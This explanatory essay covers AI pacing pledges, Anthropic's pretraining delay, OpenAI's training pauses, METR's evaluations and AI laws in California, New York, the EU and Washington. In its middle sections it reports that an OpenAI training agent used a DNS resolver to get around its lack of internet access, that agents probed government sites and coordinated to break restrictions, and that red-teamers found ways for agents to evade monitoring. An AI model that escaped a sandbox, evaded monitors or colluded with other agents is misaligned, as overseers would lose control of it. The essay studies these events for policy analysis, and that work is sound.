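| Embedded evaluators | Gives an outside team permanent access | Other companies doing the same | A legal requirement for every frontier developer |
| Delay before pretraining | Waits at least six weeks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Waits 14 days after each frontier model | Similar limits elsewhere | A statutory limit |
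| Risk assessments, tests and audits | Takes first voluntary steps | Common standards | Legislation |
| Limits on the pace of the whole frontier | Nothing | Agreement among companies | Legal cover for some forms of agreement |
| Coordination with China | Nothing | Nothing | Diplomacy, verification and export controls |

Everything in the "alone" column is a voluntary commitment that Anthropic can withdraw, as it withdrew its 2023 promise. Proposals that would slow the whole industry depend on other companies or governments.

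Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This resembles the 2023 promise, but it depends on the company's own belief, which no test can check.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be setting its own pace at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. A leading company has an interest in a slowdown that applies to everyone and preserves its lead. The November delay doesn't fit that suspicion, because Anthropic imposed it only on itself. Karpf's question about authority remains even if Amodei is sincere, because nobody elected Amodei to decide how fast the technology should advance.

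Amodei's broader strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic leads by example and competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice, and says this often makes those companies more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this advice but objected to the strategy as a whole. Anthropic has more influence over other companies when it is ahead, but staying ahead also pushes them to build more powerful AI. Amodei acknowledges that tension. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate". If so, the benefit of competitors copying them is too small to justify a faster race.

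### What the endorsements led to

Sam Altman had been considering a slowdown before the first essay appeared. On September 11, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage gave the company a commercial reason to use fewer chips for training, but that doesn't show its safety reason was false.

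Kanchwala writes in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that Altman, responding to Amodei, supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards but added that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Elon Musk also responded favorably, but his response did not commit his company to anything. Demis Hassabis had already published his plan for an American standards body in July.

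OpenAI did let in outside evaluators. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that two researchers, one from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also discovered that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns by trial and reward). OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The evaluators' work led to this improvement, but three weeks of access is much less than the permanent access Altman had endorsed.

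On November 30, hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They described human control as "both the reason to keep building AI" and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, the limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text.

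The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the essay a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the second principle, which resembles the threshold policies OpenAI and others already have. But he is right about the first, because a limit that moves as AI improves restrains a developer only if someone else decides when to move it.

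### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses were the most visible actions of the period. The company first paused frontier training for two weeks in late July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. It announced the pause on August 18, along with tighter security and monitoring. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the same day that the company had also shifted resources toward safety.

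The new security failed within about a month. On September 20 OpenAI was training an agent to search a stored copy of the web for information, with no access to the live internet. The agent found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not get online and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

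News reports described the resulting pause in different ways. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, wrote that the company had decided to "halt development". *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own, more specific account, in which the company first stopped the affected training run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause did not cover weaker models or, going by that wording, research that did not need those activities.

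OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test the system further with simulated attacks before resuming. These conditions are clearer than the one in Amodei's "we would stop", but OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met them.

On October 23, OpenAI said that it had resumed training with internet access blocked, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had restarted about three weeks earlier, on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

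The figure of 11 days is generous because it counts from the incident on September 20. OpenAI announced the wider pause on September 25, and if the pause began that day, it lasted six days. Even by the longer count, OpenAI's two pauses total only 25 days, and the company had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11. OpenAI was repairing a particular fault, as an airline does when it grounds a type of aircraft, and it ended the pauses once it was satisfied with the repair. The company expects to "hit pause" again as other problems appear.

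### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay is different because, as Amodei stressed, no incident or credible concern about one prompted it. The company decided that its alignment and security were not yet good enough to train its next generation of models, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect the model weights.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying "at least six weeks", so the delay could last longer than the fixed period in the title. Anthropic also postponed a run that had not started, whereas OpenAI stopped work in progress.

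Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is reasonable, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which may matter more in the long run. But Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that time.

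By then, Anthropic had given up its general promise to pause, and no published policy required it to stop. It chose to wait anyway, so a company can still act without a commitment. But nobody outside Anthropic could have required that delay or can require another.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

On November 5, less than four weeks before Amodei announced the delay, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks in which success is clearly defined.

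According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic had already hosted METR for a month when Amodei promised permanent access.

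The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. METR estimated that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible explanation is that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than other companies do. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

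METR also guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions keep the public from checking much of that estimate. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep competitors from using the information to speed up, which is a sensible reason in a debate about slowing down.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold.

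She is probably right if the second condition requires only that AI be the main cause. On a stricter reading, it's less clear. If speed has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.8 times the old rate. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected and not on what it had observed from current models.

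Anthropic had been less forthcoming in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of that month's risk report with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement, and the public version gave readers little reason to suspect that the estimate was so close to two.

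METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. These published criticisms are good evidence that METR is independent, and they show why a company should not be the only judge of its own thresholds.

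Some readers drew much more alarming conclusions from the November estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that each speedup makes the next one easier. One measured doubling cannot establish this, but it makes the possibility harder to dismiss.

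### Does a delay of weeks slow development?

AI companies kept releasing new models. Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks on November 18 (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, the same month it began its delay, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it about a week later. Epoch AI, the research group behind the public version of the index, scored Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record. At the pace of the previous two years, that gain would have taken about four months.

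These releases don't prove that the slowdown was insincere. Companies had trained those models before the delay, and a postponed pretraining run affects products only months later. Release dates are also a poor measure of progress, because a company can release the same improvement all at once or spread it over several launches.

If Anthropic were improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate and then stopped all progress for six weeks, it would lose as much progress as it used to make in about eleven weeks. It would then return to the speed it had before the pause. Its average for the full year would be about 1.7 times the old rate, still much faster than in 2024.

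The real effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic postponed only pretraining. Researchers can still run small experiments, improve existing models and prepare a better pretraining run. If they use the chips that the large run would have occupied, the company may recover some of the lost time. The delay could have a larger effect if competitors slowed down in response, but they might instead use the six weeks to catch up.

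Test scores alone could not show whether the delay had happened, because the fall from 1.9 to 1.7 is well inside METR's confidence interval. METR could measure Anthropic again next year and still be unable to tell. Its November estimate doesn't help either, because the work ended in October.

Anthropic's records would provide better evidence. Evaluators would need the run's actual start date and the date planned before the decision. They would also need to know how the company divided its chips among pretraining, experiments and serving customers, and how many researchers changed jobs. For the 14-day rule, they could check the logs for whether anyone used a new model for capabilities research during the waiting period. METR has already examined Anthropic's data on compute, staff and AI usage, so such a check looks feasible. Anthropic could make it more convincing by giving METR the planned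 dates of future runs, because a company can otherwise describe an ordinary late start as a safety delay.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company depend on its employees to tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

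The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without the investigation's findings. OpenAI has real secrets, and a well-meaning researcher can mishandle them. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI fired someone over contact with an evaluator less than a month after Altman endorsed giving evaluators permanent access. The effect on colleagues may be much the same either way, because they know that people who dealt with METR lost their jobs but don't know exactly what was forbidden.

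Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly criticized the state of alignment research in September and kept their jobs at Anthropic. Comparing their case with the dispute at OpenAI suggests that an employee takes a greater risk by giving an evaluator details than by telling the public that everyone may die. The comparison doesn't prove that Anthropic is more tolerant, because Hubinger and Marks expressed opinions, while the OpenAI dispute was about information. For embedded evaluation to work, companies would have to put in writing what staff may tell evaluators and let someone other than the employer decide whether staff have broken the rules.

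## How warnings have fared in national law

Only a law could give OpenAI's staff a right to speak about safety that the company cannot revoke. California has had such a law since January 2026. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain colleagues. It does not cover conversations with a private evaluator such as METR, so it might not have helped the three researchers OpenAI fired.

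Warnings about AI have met obstacles at every stage on the way to becoming enforced law. A warning has to attract attention, and a legislator has to take it up. Someone has to draft a text that a court could apply, the legislature and the executive have to accept it, and an agency has to enforce it.

The warnings of 2023 got attention and sponsors in the US Congress, but these led to little. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums that autumn with executives, researchers and critics. The roadmap that he and three colleagues published in May 2024 left the drafting of legislation to committees. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined a licensing system for advanced AI, but Congress never enacted it.

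The European Union had a big advantage because its AI bill was already under way. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. After ChatGPT and the 2023 warnings, legislators could add duties for general-purpose models to a bill that was likely to pass in some form. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers, but negotiators kept binding duties in the deal they reached that December.

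### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a detailed bill. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the outside groups that officially sponsored it. Less than nine months earlier, the center had organized the extinction statement, a single sentence that contained no request.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

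AI researchers publicly disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in a joint letter. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that the bill would hurt universities and open-source developers, who cannot control what others do with a downloaded model. Wiener partly met this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep learning team, thought the state should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone.

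More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, California state senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill. They were far fewer than the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, but they asked for much more, because they backed a specific bill with penalties. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked Wiener to remove the state's power to penalize developers before any harm had occurred. After he had largely done so, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

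Both houses passed the bill by about three to one, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted the rules to depend on whether a system was used in a risky setting.

The first objection had some merit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as evidence that developers needed less computation than before to reach a given level of performance. The second objection looks weaker after the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during an internal test. Newsom signed a law with the same computing threshold a year later, so the threshold probably wasn't his main concern. Investors, several AI companies and prominent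 Democrats in Congress had lobbied him against the bill, and he noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom asked three academics for advice on what to do instead: Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had opposed SB 1047, so its supporters had reason to worry about what the three would recommend. But Bengio was one of the draft's reviewers, and the final report of June 2025 was quite favorable to regulation.

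Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. They recommended that developers publish information about their safety practices, outsiders check the claims, the law protect whistleblowers, and the state collect reports of harmful incidents. They called this approach "trust but verify" and supported it by describing how tobacco and oil companies had withheld or misrepresented what they knew about their products' harms, though they added that AI companies' motives need not be the same.

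They also argued against those who wanted legislators to wait for proof of harm, writing that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The evidence grew while they were writing. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one evaluation, and newer models could often detect when they were being tested.

Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

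| What researchers asked for | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Power to halt dangerous development | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but developers must disclose the role of any outside evaluators |
| Safety measures announced in advance | A safety plan, with a duty of reasonable care | A published framework, which the developer must follow |
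| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| A third of AI research budgets for safety | No | No |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mostly requires companies to keep promises they have written themselves. This is stronger than a voluntary commitment, since the attorney general can penalize a company for ignoring its own framework. But a company can weaken the framework at any time if it publishes the change and gives a reason. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The penalties are also small. A million dollars is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company subject to that penalty, while SB 1047 would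 have allowed a fine of $100 million for a training run that cost $1 billion.

One provision of SB 53 is well aimed at recursive self-improvement, the danger researchers now stress. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which is where self-improvement would begin.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that Newsom signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

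### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act became weaker in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act that December. The signed act drops that prohibition and closely follows California's SB 53. It is stricter than SB 53 on incident reporting, requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

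The EU's AI Act is much stronger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

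A company can show that it complies with the Act by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The Act's main limitation is that its duties apply only to models on the European market, so a laboratory in California could use a dangerous model for its own research for some time before European law required it to do anything.

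### Washington in 2026

State AI laws can still be blocked or overridden after they pass. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by state AI laws. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury noted that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Pillsbury also described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

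But the administration was becoming more cautious about the most capable models. A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes the change to new frontier models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes Anthropic's Mythos, with its ability to find flaws in software, as a challenge to the administration's earlier approach. Anthropic had warned the public about Mythos in April, so the effect of the warning is hard to separate from that of the new capability. Unlike the signatories of an open letter, Anthropic had a working model to show officials.

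Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a government security review before release. He had postponed a signing ceremony in May because he feared the policy would weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. Participation is voluntary, and the order contains no licensing requirement, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

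Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said this forced it to take them down for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model look for exploitable flaws in software. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Fable 5 became widely available again, but only government-approved American organizations could use Mythos 5 (Associated Press, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model in a similar way at the administration's request.

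In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also quotes a White House official who denied that the government approves releases. The government had removed a frontier model from the market within days by using existing export powers, without any new law from Congress. Those powers came with no published standard for when a model is safe enough. They restricted who could use a finished model but did not slow the training of the next one.

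Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a more orderly version of this power in June. It compared frontier models to airplanes, which cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified them. Models above a certain amount of computation would have to undergo testing by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release if it found the risk from these dangers unacceptable. To limit political favoritism, it could not block a release for any other reason.

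The June proposal goes well beyond what Anthropic wanted in 2024, when it asked Wiener to remove penalties that applied before any harm had occurred. Amodei says the risks were then too vague for legislators to target well, so it made sense to start with transparency laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, both of which Anthropic supported. That is plausible for the details of testing, but SB 1047 already required outside audits and forbade the release of unreasonably dangerous models. A state that had adopted those rules in 2024 would have had two years to improve them. The June proposal's power to block releases also would not by itself prevent an accident during testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

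Trump's statements on AI went back and forth that autumn. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). The next week he told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg,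 *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

Trump's tone changed more than the law did. A task force can advise the president and coordinate agencies, but it could not license or fine AI developers without an act of Congress. But his statements suggest that he might accept limits on particular models while rejecting general rules, which is roughly what his administration did in June.

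### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the most drastic proposal on September 23, 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit building or deploying superintelligence in the United States and pause work on less powerful advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules for them.

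The definition of superintelligence changed during drafting. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of September 3, included any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Existing models arguably meet that description. The bill itself covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The new wording is better, but a court would still have to decide how to count "most" tasks, and a developer could hardly test for the second criterion safely.

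Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Stan describes changes to a system's own functions as a warning sign for the department to monitor, which is much milder than a ban. If the bill does ban any system that can deceive people, it could apply to many models already on sale.

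The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that, so the bill's threshold is slightly lower than that of the 2023 pause letter, which came more than three years earlier. By 2026 the threshold would cover many models far from the frontier, although Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

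The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This is a more definite ending than the 2023 letter had, but a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty. The newest cabinet department, Homeland Security, opened within months of its founding law because it absorbed 22 existing agencies. A department of AI would have to hire many of its experts from the companies subject to the pause.

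After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state forces a company to dissolve. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

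Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could turn out wonderful or terrible and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, and said he was not speaking for his employer. These employees went much further than the July signatories had to, because they supported a law that would stop their own companies' main projects and could send colleagues to prison.

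Other people who worry about AI were less enthusiastic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

Bernie Sanders' bill has very little chance of becoming law soon. Cappelletti wrote that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on even milder rules. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, but any bill not passed by early January lapses and must be reintroduced. Trump could also veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Still, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) concluded that Sanders evidently saw an audience for much more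 aggressive policy, even if the bill failed.

### Did the warnings cause the laws?

A law that follows a warning may have had other causes. The order of events rules out any cause that came after the decision. Wording that legislators copied from a warning shows that they read it. Legislators' own accounts are also useful, although politicians tend to cite whatever makes a bill look well supported. A further question is whether an incident, a lobbying campaign or a change in public opinion would have produced the same law without the warning.

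SB 53 is the clearest success, and it probably would not have passed without the warnings. Legislators had no rogue AI disaster to respond to in 2024 or 2025, and companies were not asking California for new duties when Wiener started. The link between the warnings and the law is also unusually direct. A group that organized the extinction statement helped sponsor SB 1047, the veto of that bill led to the expert report, and Wiener said he had based the expanded SB 53 on the report. The law's main parts, on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers, correspond to the report's recommendations.

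California's law is much milder than the bill Hinton and Bengio had called the minimum. Three things explain its mildness better than the warnings do: the governor's veto of that bill, the industry's opposition, and the fact that several large companies already published safety frameworks and could comply cheaply. Researchers got California to regulate catastrophic risk, but the governor and the companies had more influence over how it did so.

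Sanders's attempts to stop AI development have so far failed. He and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on September 3. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that Sanders later reacted to Jacob Coxon's resignation by writing that he would soon introduce the bill. The resignation therefore did not prompt the bill, though it may have brought it more attention.

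Earlier warnings clearly reached Sanders. In March 2026 he introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), to stop the construction of AI data centers. Its findings quote the 2023 pause letter at length, along with the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, protected workers from displacement, kept electricity bills down and required data centers to create union jobs. The signatories of the pause letter had asked for none of that. Sanders used their words to support a broader program, so the quotations are stronger evidence that the warnings influenced his arguments than that they influenced his aims.

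In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors of the September bill give most weight to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents coordinated to break their restrictions. They also quote promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their systems became too dangerous, and present the bill as a way to hold the companies to them. They claim that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises, which is a little unfair to OpenAI, since it had paused training for two weeks. But their argument shows that voluntary commitments have an unexpected use, because legislators can quote them when asking for a binding rule.

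Public opinion is another possible cause. Cappelletti cites a poll in which 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. That concern could help explain the data center bill, but it explains a ban on superintelligence less well. The warnings supplied some of the arguments for Sanders's bills and the summer's incidents probably supplied the urgency, but neither could give him a majority.

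### Should scientists agree on policy advice?

Famous AI scientists were on both sides of SB 1047 when Newsom considered it. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, thinks the field should do more to settle such disagreements. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), he argues that the field has many ways to produce evidence and a few to summarize it, notably the international safety report that Bengio leads, but no established way for scientists to work out what they agree on.

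Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, do this job. More than 16,000 people from many branches of the field attended in person in 2024, so a consensus reached there would be hard to dismiss as the view of a small group. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its authors discuss the evidence until they agree instead of voting, use standard terms for degrees of uncertainty, and put dissenting comments on the record. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. Bommasani would start small, with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after.

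He suggests that two technical questions often hold up policy. The first is which tests of a model are reliable enough. The AI Act requires developers to use methods "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed on what those are. The second is where to set thresholds. Some researchers think the amount of training computation is a useful measure of risk, some think it is too crude, and others would use it only alongside other measures. A consensus on this would have helped in 2024, when Newsom criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest models.

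Many researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of politics. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, and that he would limit the effort to questions that depend on scientific expertise. That limit is reasonable for testing methods, but it is hard to maintain. Scientists can estimate how often a threshold would miss a dangerous model, but it is a political decision how many misses are acceptable and how much developers should have to spend to avoid them.

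Others would object that AI researchers disagree too much, but Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed, and reached agreement only through sustained effort. People who disagree about the danger may still agree on how to measure it. But AI policy has much less time. The climate panel publishes a major assessment about every five years, while the California group took nine months and still had to add new evidence of danger between its March draft and its June report. The conference also depends heavily on money from AI companies, which have an interest in the outcome. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, as they do in peer review.

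He raises the most serious objection himself. Critics of the climate panel say its search for agreement leads it to favor the outcomes scientists expect and play down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about extreme possibilities, so a consensus process might produce good advice on testing methods and almost nothing on extinction.

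## How warnings have fared in international agreements

In November 2023, five months after the extinction statement, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England stating that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed. Governments had accepted much of the scientists' warning, but three years later no international agreement limits how anyone trains a frontier model.

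### The summits

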